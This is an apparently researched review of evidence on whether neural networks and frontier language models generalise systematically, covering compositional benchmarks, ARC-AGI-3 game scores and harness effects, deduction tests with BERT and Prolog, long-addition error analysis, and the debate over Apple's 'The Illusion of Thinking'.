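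The researchers had found much weaker recombination in an earlier study of mathematics problems. They suggest that code is easier to combine because a programmer can often merge two working modules, while a mathematics problem may need a new strategy to connect its parts. This explanation seems right, and it limits what we can conclude about reasoning in general from a success with code.

Rewards can also teach a model a strategy it seems not to have had. Sun and colleagues invented a new programming notation for a puzzle game about sorting robots, and the model failed every problem in one family even with 128 attempts at each. They first gave partial credit for passing some of the tests, then rewarded only complete solutions. After about 450 further training steps with hardly any success, accuracy rose abruptly and eventually reached 100% on unseen problems from that family. On a harder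 family, partial credit never led to a full solution. The near-zero score on new kinds of motion therefore shows that training on the familiar kinds did not teach the model the strategy it needed, but such a model might still be able to learn it.

### When a new combination is not a new function

Any score for systematic generalisation depends on which combinations the tester counts as new. Suppose one operation sorts a string's letters into alphabetical order and another shifts each letter one place forward, so that a becomes b and z becomes a. Sorting "cab" and then shifting it gives "bcd", and so does shifting it and then sorting it. The order matters only if the string contains a z, and about 79% of random six-letter strings don't, since (25/26)⁶ ≈ 0.79. A network trained on one order and tested on the other can therefore get nearly four in five answers right by still applying the order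 it was trained on.

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) argue that many apparent successes on new sequences of operations arise because those sequences are equivalent to ones seen in training, meaning that they give the same outputs. They trained small transformers on some sequences of six string operations and tested them on others, varying the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in training. Models trained to give only the final answer did well when this share was high, but their accuracy fell almost to zero when no test sequence had an equivalent.

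The researchers linked any two sequences that agreed on as little as 1% of random inputs, and kept each linked group entirely in training or entirely in the test. The near-zero scores therefore come from a demanding test, in which the functions hardly ever agree with any in training. But the criticism of earlier tests still holds, because splitting sequences at random puts equivalent ones in both training and test.

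It applies to models that answer directly. Models that wrote out each intermediate result were instead mainly sensitive to what Pruthi and colleagues call module coverage, which is whether each operation occurred in the same positions, and next to the same neighbours, in training as in the test. Accuracy fell steadily for both kinds of model as the mismatch grew. SCAN's "jump" split is an extreme case of this mismatch, since "jump" never had a neighbour in training. The objection about equivalence does not apply to that split, because no training command called for JUMP JUMP.

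Most of the evidence from reinforcement learning also still holds. Those models write out their working, the Countdown patterns already treat algebraically equal expressions as the same, and a simulator that handled only a rotating box would fail if the box also moved. But larger models can be affected too. When Pruthi and colleagues added equivalent programs to the data for fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, its score rose significantly on a coding benchmark that tests predictions of a program's output.

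Similarity between test and training data matters even when the two are not exactly equivalent. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image models to identify properties such as shape, colour and size. Accuracy on new combinations generally rose with the number of properties a test image shared with its closest training example. No model generalised to property values absent from training.

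A benchmark can also be too easy because its inputs specify what to combine. The command "jump twice and walk", for example, lists the actions in order. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, instead gave transformers two six-by-six grids of digits and asked for a series of moves, such as shifting a row or rotating a small block, that would turn one into the other. Their largest model, with 88 million weights, solved 79.6% of an ordinary held-out test. It solved 55.3% of problems whose moves were chosen to partly cancel or hide each other's effects, and 15.8% of the hardest third of those problems.

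The hardest third needed 9 to 12 moves while training stopped at 9, so length explains some of that drop, but a gap remained within the training lengths. When Qi and colleagues supplied every move except the last, or limited how far the moves could interact, scores returned to roughly the level of the held-out test. The gap may not measure systematic generalisation alone, because finding a hidden series of moves is a search problem and these models had to answer without writing out any steps of the search.

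### Games with unstated rules

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, also withholds the rules. It consists of 135 small games on a two-dimensional grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what each action does and how to win. The games use only basic ideas such as objects and movement, so the parts should be familiar even though each game is new. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed, so 50% does not mean that the model finished half the games.

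In spring 2026, the strongest models could barely play the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and examines 160 recorded games for the reasons. The most common fault was failing to combine correct observations. In one game, Opus identified by its sixth action that one control turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the container and then dip it to reproduce the target picture.

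The models also treated new games as old ones. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a puzzle about combinations of keys as the arcade game Breakout. A model could also finish a level using a wrong rule. Opus completed the first level of another game in 37 actions using the wrong rule that a click teleported its character, when the real rule involved matching shapes and pushing them. The difference mattered on the next level, and Opus never recovered. A held-out test can likewise fail to expose a wrong rule if that rule happens to agree with the right one on the test.

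These diagnoses are based on what the models wrote about their own play. ARC Prize used AI coding tools to compare this text with a known strategy for each game, then checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5's explanations came from a separate run because it returned none in the scored run.

The scores were low partly because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew long. OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games under those conditions and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and replace old messages with a summary. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, but the explanation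 is plausible, because a player who forgets earlier discoveries would struggle to learn a game.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With a harness that preserved its reasoning between actions, it scored 99.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. Many reports compared Sol's score with the 99.9% instead, including one from the technology site TNW, which TNW corrected in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

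A better harness cannot explain that rise, because both models used the standard one. Astra's results also suggest that its remaining difficulty there was more in keeping track of the game than in understanding it. On the standard harness, its score varied between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on its reasoning setting. When it could keep its reasoning, it scored above 96% at every setting, and in one such run it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The faults that ARC Prize had catalogued in May were therefore not permanent limits of language models, and it would have been wrong to conclude from scores below 1%, which were surpassed within months, that such systems cannot form and combine new rules.

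We can't tell from the rise how Astra came to do this. In the SCAN and Countdown experiments, the researchers knew which combinations the model had trained on, but the training data of large language models are mostly unknown, as Pruthi and colleagues note. Astra may be better at working out unfamiliar rules, or it may have trained on so many kinds of game that few of ARC Prize's were far from something it had practised, or both. The second explanation would make Astra a much larger version of Lake and Baroni's network. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence, and points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. A player also sees the result of each action and can correct a wrong idea, whereas a model that has to give a single answer to a sum or a logic problem gets no such feedback.

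## Logical deduction with more steps or unfamiliar content

In a deduction, the network has to find which of the given rules applies, whereas in a long sum a digit's column determines what to do with it. The network may also need each conclusion again several steps later. Deduction depth is the number of inference steps a proof has to chain together. For example, proving "Alice is proud" from "Alice is kind", "if kind, then calm" and "if calm, then proud" takes two steps, so its depth is 2.

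### Counting rules instead of following them

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT, a transformer from 2018, on deduction problems. Each problem lists facts about Alice and rules with one to three conditions, and BERT had to decide whether a further statement about her follows. The problems had 5 to 30 adjectives, up to 120 rules and reasoning depths from 0 to 6.

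The researchers wrote two programs to generate the problems. The rule-first program picks facts and rules at random and then works out what follows. The label-first program decides which statements will be true and then picks rules that agree with those decisions. Both programs can produce any problem in the set, and the logic is the same, so a network that has learned the logic should do well on problems from either. The table shows BERT's accuracy at four depths.

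| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

After training on both kinds of problem, BERT was almost perfect on both. It then scored 55.2% at depth 6 on problems from a slightly altered label-first program, where guessing would give 50%.

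A small example shows how a network can do well without applying the rules. Suppose the only fact is A, the question is whether D follows, and every rule has the form "if X, then Y", where X and Y are different letters from A to D. There are 12 possible rules.

- With one random rule, D follows only if the rule is "if A, then D", which has a probability of 1/12, or 8%.
- With two rules, D follows for 13 of the 66 possible pairs, or 20%. Eleven pairs include "if A, then D", and two build a chain through B or C.
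- With three rules, D follows for 75 of the 220 possible sets, or 34%.
- With all 12 rules, D always follows.

An extra rule can add conclusions but never remove any, so "yes" becomes a better guess as the number of rules grows. In the rule-first data, 49.9% of the statements followed when there were 38 rules, and 92.7% when there were 80.

To test whether BERT used this cue, Zhang and colleagues generated rule-first problems in which the number of rules, up to 80, no longer predicted the answer. The original network's accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on these problems. A network trained on them scored 68.1% on label-first problems of that depth, compared with 57.3% for the original. BERT had therefore relied on the number of rules to some extent, but removing this cue only partly fixed the failure. Other cues include the number of facts and the average number of conditions per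 rule. When the researchers combined three cues, they found a group of problems in which 99.1% of the answers were "yes". Balancing such a group takes an enormous amount of generated data because the "no" examples are rare.

They conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. This seems right for the network trained on label-first problems, which failed on rule-first problems even at depth 1. The network trained on rule-first problems scored above 99% on label-first problems up to depth 2, so it may have learned to follow short chains and relied on cues for longer ones.

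### How far one pass can take a chain

BERT was large enough to solve these problems properly, as Zhang and colleagues proved by choosing its weights by hand. The first layer sorts the text into facts and rules, and each later layer applies every rule whose conditions are already proved. Given A and the rules "if A, then B", "if B, then C" and "if C, then D", three successive layers add B, C and D in turn. A network with n layers can take at least n − 2 steps this way. Their 12-layer version made no errors on problems up to depth 10, so a lack of layers cannot explain the failures at depth 6.

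A faster method joins the rules before using any facts. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, give the example of a chain from A to E through B, C and D. One layer can join neighbouring rules to produce "if A, then C", "if B, then D" and "if C, then E". The next layer can join two of these into "if A, then E". Each layer roughly doubles the number of steps a single rule covers, so an eight-step chain needs about three rounds of joining instead of eight separate steps. But when rules have several conditions, joining them produces rules with even more conditions, and the number of possible combinations can grow exponentially.

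Vompa and Tammet found signs of both methods in a trained network with eight layers. On problems of depth d, the answer began to settle after about log₂ d layers when every rule had one condition, but settled only after d layers when every rule had three. Neither method lets a fixed number of layers handle every depth. This fits Merrill and Sabharwal's result that one pass is probably not enough for deduction from such rules in general.

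### Training without the shortcuts

Vompa and Tammet wanted to know how well a transformer can deduce without written steps if training discourages the shortcuts. They trained small transformers on rule-first problems with at most 30 statements and a depth of at most 6, and tested them on problems with up to 60 statements and a depth of up to 12. They made three main changes to the usual training:

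- They gave most problems a near-twin with the opposite answer. To make a provable statement unprovable, they removed rules or facts until the proof failed, and usually put in useless ones to keep the totals similar. The correlation between the number of rules and the answer fell from 0.28 to 0.02.
- They let every part of the problem attend to every other part. In an ordinary language model, each token can attend only to earlier text, so the model processes a rule without access to any fact that comes after it.
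- They trained the same network both to answer directly and to write out the deduction, without letting either output see the other.

Training on written deductions improved direct answers the most, raising their accuracy on label-first problems within the training depth by an average of 19 percentage points. The near-twins added another 7 points when the network also trained on written deductions, but lowered accuracy on rule-first problems by 27 points when it did not. This suggests that a network trained only on final answers depends heavily on the shortcuts and has difficulty learning a better method when they are removed.

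The table shows accuracy on label-first problems for networks with all three changes.

| Layers | Form of answer | Depth up to 6, up to 30 statements | Depth 7–12, up to 30 statements | Depth 7–12, up to 60 statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Direct | 85.7% | 62.7% | 55.4% |
| 8 | Written steps | 97.4% | 87.1% | 60.8% |
| 32 | Direct | 99.6% | 72.0% | 59.7% |
| 32 | Written steps | 99.8% | 92.3% | 71.3% |
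| 128 | Direct | 100.0% | 93.2% | 78.0% |
| 128 | Written steps | 99.9% | 98.3% | 83.0% |

On problems no deeper than those in training, a network with enough layers could answer directly as well as it could with written steps, even though the test problems came from a different generator. Statistical cues therefore do not make deduction unlearnable, although the results with BERT might suggest that they do. The researchers did give the network a lot of help, by supplying the steps of the deductions and labelling each token as part of a fact, a condition or a conclusion.

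The number of layers again explains the errors poorly on problems beyond the training depth. Applying one rule per layer should let 16 layers handle depth 12, but the 16-layer network got only 60.3% of the deeper problems right. Vompa and Tammet say they cannot fully explain why so many more layers were necessary. The 96-layer network also did worse on deeper problems than the 64-layer one. A network that repeated a single layer eight times reached 96% direct accuracy within the training depth, compared with 89% for one with eight separate layers, but both scored 63% on deeper problems.

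Ordinary language models depend much more on written steps. When Vompa and Tammet gave label-first problems to open models with about 30 billion weights, the accuracy of direct answers fell to chance from depth 2 onwards. With chain of thought, Qwen3 stayed above 90% accuracy up to depth 6, the deepest they tested.

### Facts stored in the weights

In the problems so far, the prompt contains every fact needed. Language models also have to draw conclusions from facts they learned in training, and they can fail at this even when it takes only one step. In 2023, Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues described one such failure, which they named the reversal curse. They trained language models on invented statements of the form "A is B", such as that a certain person composed a certain piece of music. When asked who composed the piece, the models were no more likely to give the right name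 than a random one. The researchers found a similar gap with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

The failure occurs because training on "A is B" makes B more likely after A but gives the model no practice in producing A after B. Berglund and colleagues report that models can usually reverse the statement when it is in the prompt, where the model can attend to either name. In 2024, Olga Golovneva and colleagues at Meta also trained models on text in reverse order, with names kept intact, and these models did far better on reversed questions. Because this method adds the missing direction to the training data, it does not show that a model can infer the reverse for itself.

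Combining two stored facts is harder. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned who Barack's wife is and when Michelle was born, but cannot output when Barack's wife was born unless it outputs her name first. In an ordinary transformer, the early layers look up "Michelle". The later layers then have to look up her year of birth, but training may have stored that fact only in the early layers, where the model normally uses it.

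One remedy is to use the same weights in every layer, so that a fact is available at every stage. In 2024, Boshi Wang and colleagues studied how transformers learn such two-step questions during grokking, the delayed improvement that also occurs in modular addition. According to He and colleagues, transformers with shared weights can eventually answer two-step questions about facts that were never combined in training. They do this by finding the middle entity, Michelle in the example, in their middle layers.

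He and colleagues tested what these transformers had learned, using 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. They trained the network on every fact by itself but excluded 2,000 of the facts from its two-step training questions. The network fitted its training questions after about 100,000 training steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to find the right middle entity for the reserved facts, but its final answers became reliable only after about a million steps. A network that also saw each reserved fact combined with ordinary ones reached the same procedure within 300,000 steps. He and colleagues conclude that the long training gradually brings more facts into a procedure the network already uses for others, rather than producing a new way of reasoning.

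The researchers then taught the trained network 2,000 new facts. When a question needed a new fact for the first step and an old one for the second, the network could often answer almost immediately. When the new fact belonged in the second step, the network found the right middle entity but could not complete that step. A general rule for looking up one fact and then another would work with a new fact in either place. This network's rule was partly tied to particular facts, although the network had passed the usual test on unseen combinations.

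A network could also reach high accuracy without using the intended procedure. In one experiment, He and colleagues added training questions only for reserved facts in the second step. Accuracy rose late in training, as in grokking, but the network's correct answers did not depend on finding the middle entity. The network later failed to combine new facts with old ones. These results apply to small transformers with shared weights that answer directly. A model that writes down the middle entity can treat the second step as an ordinary question about a fact it knows.

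### Familiar words and the order of premises

A valid argument remains valid whatever its terms mean, as in Marcus's example of inferring "frum" from "glork". But *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews evidence that language models have more difficulty with abstract or unfamiliar topics. Researchers call this the content effect, and people show a similar one. The order of the information can also change a model's answer, partly because each token can attend only to earlier ones. The correct conclusion does not depend on the order of the premises, so this is a failure of inference.

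The content effect may be small in the strongest recent models. When Dong and colleagues tested GPT-5 on syllogisms, using ordinary words instead of random strings slightly improved its explanations and slightly worsened its verdicts. Syllogisms have only two premises, though, and the effect could matter more in arguments with thousands.

### Proofs with thousands of premises

In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) tested reasoning models on much deeper deductions. In the programming language Prolog, a program consists of facts and rules. The test programs use meaningless symbols, partly to avoid the content effect. A rule might state that p(X, Y) holds if q(Y, X) and s(X) hold. To prove p(o1, o2), the model has to prove q(o2, o1) and s(o1), and continue until every branch of the proof ends in a stated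 fact.

The researchers used simple logic programs in which each predicate, such as p or q, has only one rule, no rule refers back to itself, and there are no dead ends to explore. They wrote 100 programs for each even depth from 0 to 22. Each program has one provable and one unprovable query, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They made queries unprovable by changing a single fact that the proof needs.

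At depth 22, the longest branch of the proof has 22 steps, but the whole proof is far larger. A typical program has 95 rules and 268 facts at depth 10, and about 2,400 rules and 6,400 facts at depth 22. If a query is provable, its proof uses every rule and fact in the program. An ordinary Prolog interpreter solves even the largest programs in about half a second.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested eight models released between February and April 2026. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, including reasoning, or 82,000 for the Qwen models. All were nearly perfect on shallow problems, but most fell towards chance after depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 until depth 12, then dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16 and ended near chance. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until about depth 16 and scored 67% at depth 20. The researchers did not test later models such as GPT-6 Astra,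 so these results do not show the current limit.

Because every fact is part of the proof, deeper problems are also longer. To separate the effects of depth and length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked four open models questions of different depths about the same programs, each about 2,600 tokens long. Average accuracy fell from 85.5% at depth 0, where the model only has to check whether a fact is in the list, to 68.3% at depth 10. In the original test, the same models got 99.1% of depth-0 problems right when these were about 133 tokens long. Length and depth both reduce accuracy, and a long list of irrelevant statements can cause errors even when no inference is needed.

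### Short proofs that are hard to find

*JustLogic* (2025) tests shorter deductive arguments, with up to seven inferences. Its results now include GPT-5.5, whose accuracy stays nearly flat as the arguments grow, while the accuracy of OpenAI's older o1-mini falls steeply. However, even in the largest arguments, the seven inferences rarely form a single chain. The longest chain in these arguments averages 4.67 steps, so the benchmark covers depths at which GPT-5.5 also did well in Prolog.

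*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents ProofGrid, a benchmark in which models write, check or complete whole proofs. It mostly uses natural deduction, a way of writing proofs in small steps. For example, to prove "if P, then Q", a model can assume P and derive Q from it. A program checks each step, so a model can't get credit by guessing yes or no. Problems and solutions usually take up no more than a few pages.

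On the basic proof-writing task, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%. On a harder proof-writing task, OpenAI's o3 scored 22%. All these models date from 2025, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou report very rapid progress since late 2024. The strongest models now do well on several basic tasks, but none had solved the hardest ones when the researchers published their results.

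The Prolog benchmark is difficult because the model has to carry out thousands of steps without overlooking anything, even though the next step is always obvious. ProofGrid's text is short, but the model has to choose which assumption to make and which premises to use. A model can therefore be good at finding short proofs and bad at checking long ones. Depth alone also understates how quickly the Prolog problems get harder, since going from depth 10 to depth 22 roughly doubles the longest chain but multiplies the number of facts by 24.

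### Whether the rule is missing or misapplied

Al-Negheimish and colleagues conclude that frontier models have not learned a robust, general procedure for even these simple proofs. The scores support this conclusion if "robust" means that the procedure works on problems of any size. The models may still have learned the right rule, though, because a model that applies it but sometimes overlooks a fact would also fail on the largest problems.

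The models' errors give some evidence that they overlook facts. As the programs grew, most models answered "unprovable" more often, although half the queries were provable. Overlooking one necessary fact makes a model wrongly reject a provable query, but leaves its answer to an unprovable query correct. A model that overlooked one fact in 5,000 would reject about 5% of provable queries at depth 10 and 72% at depth 22. GPT-5.5's summaries of its reasoning fit this explanation. On provable queries that it got wrong, it typically began the proof correctly and then wrongly claimed that the program lacked a fact.

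Some models also seem to stop checking, so overlooked facts are probably not the whole explanation. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "unprovable" for 97 of the 100 provable queries and 91 of the 100 unprovable ones, so its answers barely distinguished between the two. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth. At depth 22, where there are about 8,800 rules and facts, that is little more than two tokens for each, and copying one out takes about seven. These models therefore cannot have written out the whole proof, and must have either checked many of the facts without writing anything or not checked them at all.

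A higher output limit would therefore not help these models unless they learned to use it. It might help the Qwen3.5 models, which often ran out of tokens before answering, even at depth 10.

A model can also give a correct answer without reasoning correctly. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of the unprovable queries at depth 22, but named the missing fact in only 34 cases. In 21 others, it wrongly named something that the program could prove, and in the rest it gave a vague explanation or none. These counts come from summaries, since OpenAI keeps the full reasoning private, and the researchers relied mostly on GPT-5.5 itself to analyse the summaries. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about an unexplained "no" when such a model is used to check whether a policy permits something.

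ProofGrid provides more direct evidence that models misapply rules they have. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often make a logical error in a proof but reject the same inference when they judge it separately. A model that didn't understand the inference should fail at both tasks. However, the model might recognise valid steps in one way and produce them in another, rather than use one general rule for both, much as models trained on "A is B" can use the fact in one direction but not the other.

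The older results suggest that the systems they tested were missing a rule. BERT's accuracy on equally deep problems fell when only the problem generator changed, and the transformers could use a new fact in the first step but not in the second. A small, constant error rate at each step would not explain either result. For frontier models with chain of thought, a mostly correct procedure with lapses in retrieval and effort explains more of the evidence than a missing rule does. A stronger test would require a model to write out every step of the large Prolog proofs, and then check whether the remaining errors were scattered or kept occurring with the same kinds of rule.

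## Long computations by frontier reasoning models

On the largest Prolog proofs, the models of early 2026 mostly seemed to have the right procedure but to overlook facts or stop checking. Adding two long numbers tests more cleanly whether a model can carry a procedure through to the end, because each column needs only the small addition table and a computer can check the whole answer. Small transformers trained only on digit strings usually fail on numbers longer than those in their training data. Frontier models might avoid this failure because they are much larger, have read far more arithmetic and can write out their working.

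### Misaligned numbers and borderline carries

Language models still made errors in long addition in 2025. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026) gave six models 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits, with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to Python stayed close to perfect, and it still made errors when it did not run a program or miscopied the program's result.

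Bie and colleagues do not report the reasoning effort, thinking budget or temperature for any model. The prompt asked for just the answer, but a reasoning model may still have worked through the sum in hidden reasoning before replying. The results therefore show how these models handled a plain request, and are only weak evidence of what they could do with long written working.

The researchers compared each wrong answer with the answers that particular faults would produce. Two faults explained most of the errors:

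- **Misalignment.** The model adds the numbers as if one of them had moved sideways. The correct sum of 412,358 and 271,604 is 683,962, but moving the first number one place to the left gives 4,123,580 + 271,604 = 4,395,184. An answer counted as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a sum shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.
- **Borderline carries.** The model carries from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. In 352 + 245 = 597, the tens column adds up to 9, and a model that wrongly carries from it writes 697.

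Misaligned numbers and borderline carries together account for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of Claude's errors were borderline carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini mostly misaligned the numbers. Both are mistakes in performing column addition, so the models seem to use a procedure close to it.

GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, possibly because of how it splits numbers into tokens. Like Llama 3.1 8B, it groups digits in threes from the left, which leaves a shorter token at the end unless the length is a multiple of three. It splits 123456 into 123 and 456, so the second token stands for 456. It splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, so the second token stands for 4,560. If the model treats the short last token like a full one, it puts every other digit in the wrong column.

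The size of the shifts also suggests that tokenisation contributes to the misalignment. The models most often misaligned numbers by the length of one token, which is three digits for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o and one digit for Gemini and Gemma. Longer tokens are not worse in themselves, because the models with single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall. The evidence is correlational, since Bie and colleagues did not change how any model groups digits, but it agrees with the earlier finding that grouping digits from the right improves accuracy.

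### From one column to a hundred

For borderline carries, we can calculate how a small chance of error grows with length. A column contains one of 100 equally likely pairs of digits. If no carry comes in, ten pairs add up to 9 and nine add up to 10. If a carry does come in, nine pairs bring the total to 9 and ten bring it to 10. Either way, 19 pairs in 100 are borderline, so a 100-digit sum has about 19 borderline columns. If the model gets each of these wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and makes no other errors, the chance of a correct sum is about

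(1 − p)¹⁹.

A 1,000-digit sum has about 190 borderline columns, so the exponent becomes 190.

| Chance of error on a borderline column | 100-digit sum correct | 1,000-digit sum correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38% | 0.006% |
| 1% | 83% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 83% |

Bie and colleagues tested the assumption that errors are independent on sums with exactly 15 borderline columns. They set p for each model so that the formula matched its overall error rate, and looked at where the first carry error occurred. If errors are independent, a model should get exactly i borderline columns right before its first error with probability p(1 − p)ⁱ. The observed distributions were often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B, though several models were less likely to err on the last borderline column.

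This is good evidence that the carry errors are mostly scattered mistakes by models that usually apply the rule correctly. The misalignments look different because they depend on the number's length and how it splits into tokens. Bie and colleagues conclude that models have not learned a reliable way to add, and that scaling alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

### Newer models with high reasoning effort

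Results from later models make that forecast look too pessimistic, though scaling may not be the only reason. In *Sketchpad*, a preprint dated 31 October, Mohsenvand (2026) compared ten language models on 220 problems, 20 at each length. The sums had 10 to 1,000 digits, and the multiplications used numbers of 2 to 20 digits. The frontier models ran at high reasoning effort, with up to 32,768 tokens for their working and answer combined. Mohsenvand was also testing his own system, which computes with an outside memory and got every problem right, so he stood to benefit from the other models' errors. However, he chose the problems and the scoring rule in advance.

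The table shows how many problems six of the models got exactly right. Each column is out of 20 except the last, which is out of 220.

| Model | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 20-digit products | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 199 |
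| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 156 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 149 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product right, and all their errors were on 300-digit or 1,000-digit sums. A model that got 1% of borderline columns wrong would get about 11 of the 300-digit sums and 3 of the 1,000-digit sums right. GPT-6.1 Sol got 18 and 19 right, so its error rate on those columns must be far below 1%.

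The models failed in different ways. Nine of Gemini's 13 errors came from running out of tokens, as did most errors by the open-weight models, so a larger token budget might raise their scores. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished every answer well within the budget. Their wrong answers looked just like their correct ones but differed from the true sum in anywhere from 1 to 637 digits. One missed carry usually changes only a digit or two, so an answer with hundreds of wrong digits probably has a misaligned or missing stretch of digits, although Mohsenvand did not classify the errors.

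Mohsenvand tested newer models than Bie and colleagues did, and specified high reasoning effort where they gave no setting. His prompt also asked for the exact integer in a box and did not tell the models to write only the answer. We therefore cannot tell from the two sets of scores how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from more reasoning. High effort alone was not enough, since gpt-oss-120b also ran at its highest setting and got only half the 100-digit sums right, mostly because it ran out of tokens.

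The samples are also small. Mohsenvand ran each model once per problem, and a model that failed one 100-digit sum in ten would still have a 12% chance of getting all 20 right. The one-point difference between GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore too small to be informative. The comparison does show that the best models can now usually add numbers far longer than 100 digits, and that they give no warning when they make an error.

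### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument that reasoning models cannot sustain long computations is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., June 2025), which tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

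In all four puzzles, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Reasoning models did better than the corresponding standard models on puzzles of medium size, but both failed on large ones. The reasoning models wrote less working as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, although they had tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned general methods for solving such problems.

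*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, argued that the experiments were at fault. One objection is that long solutions exceed the 64,000-token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 82,000. Lawsen is right that scores above 12 disks measured the token limit, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes from a revised version of their paper.

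However, most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks, as Lawsen accepts. He suggests that these models cut their answers short, and cites an output in which a model wrote that it was doing so to save space. Stopping early does not explain errors near the start of a solution. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a repeat of the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens, which no answer reached.

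Lawsen's second objection concerns River Crossing, in which actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a puzzle with n pairs and a boat for k people has a solution only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs across, but the original experiment included puzzles with six or more and counted the models' answers as failures. This was a serious mistake, but it doesn't explain most of the result, because the models already did badly with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

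Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. They almost always succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. A model that writes a correct program can produce the rule even if it cannot write out all 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so a model could recall one without understanding it. But even a recalled program contains the whole rule, so a missing rule is a poor explanation for the failures on this puzzle. River Crossing may be different, because a solution of 11 moves is too short for errors to compound much. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of that puzzle.

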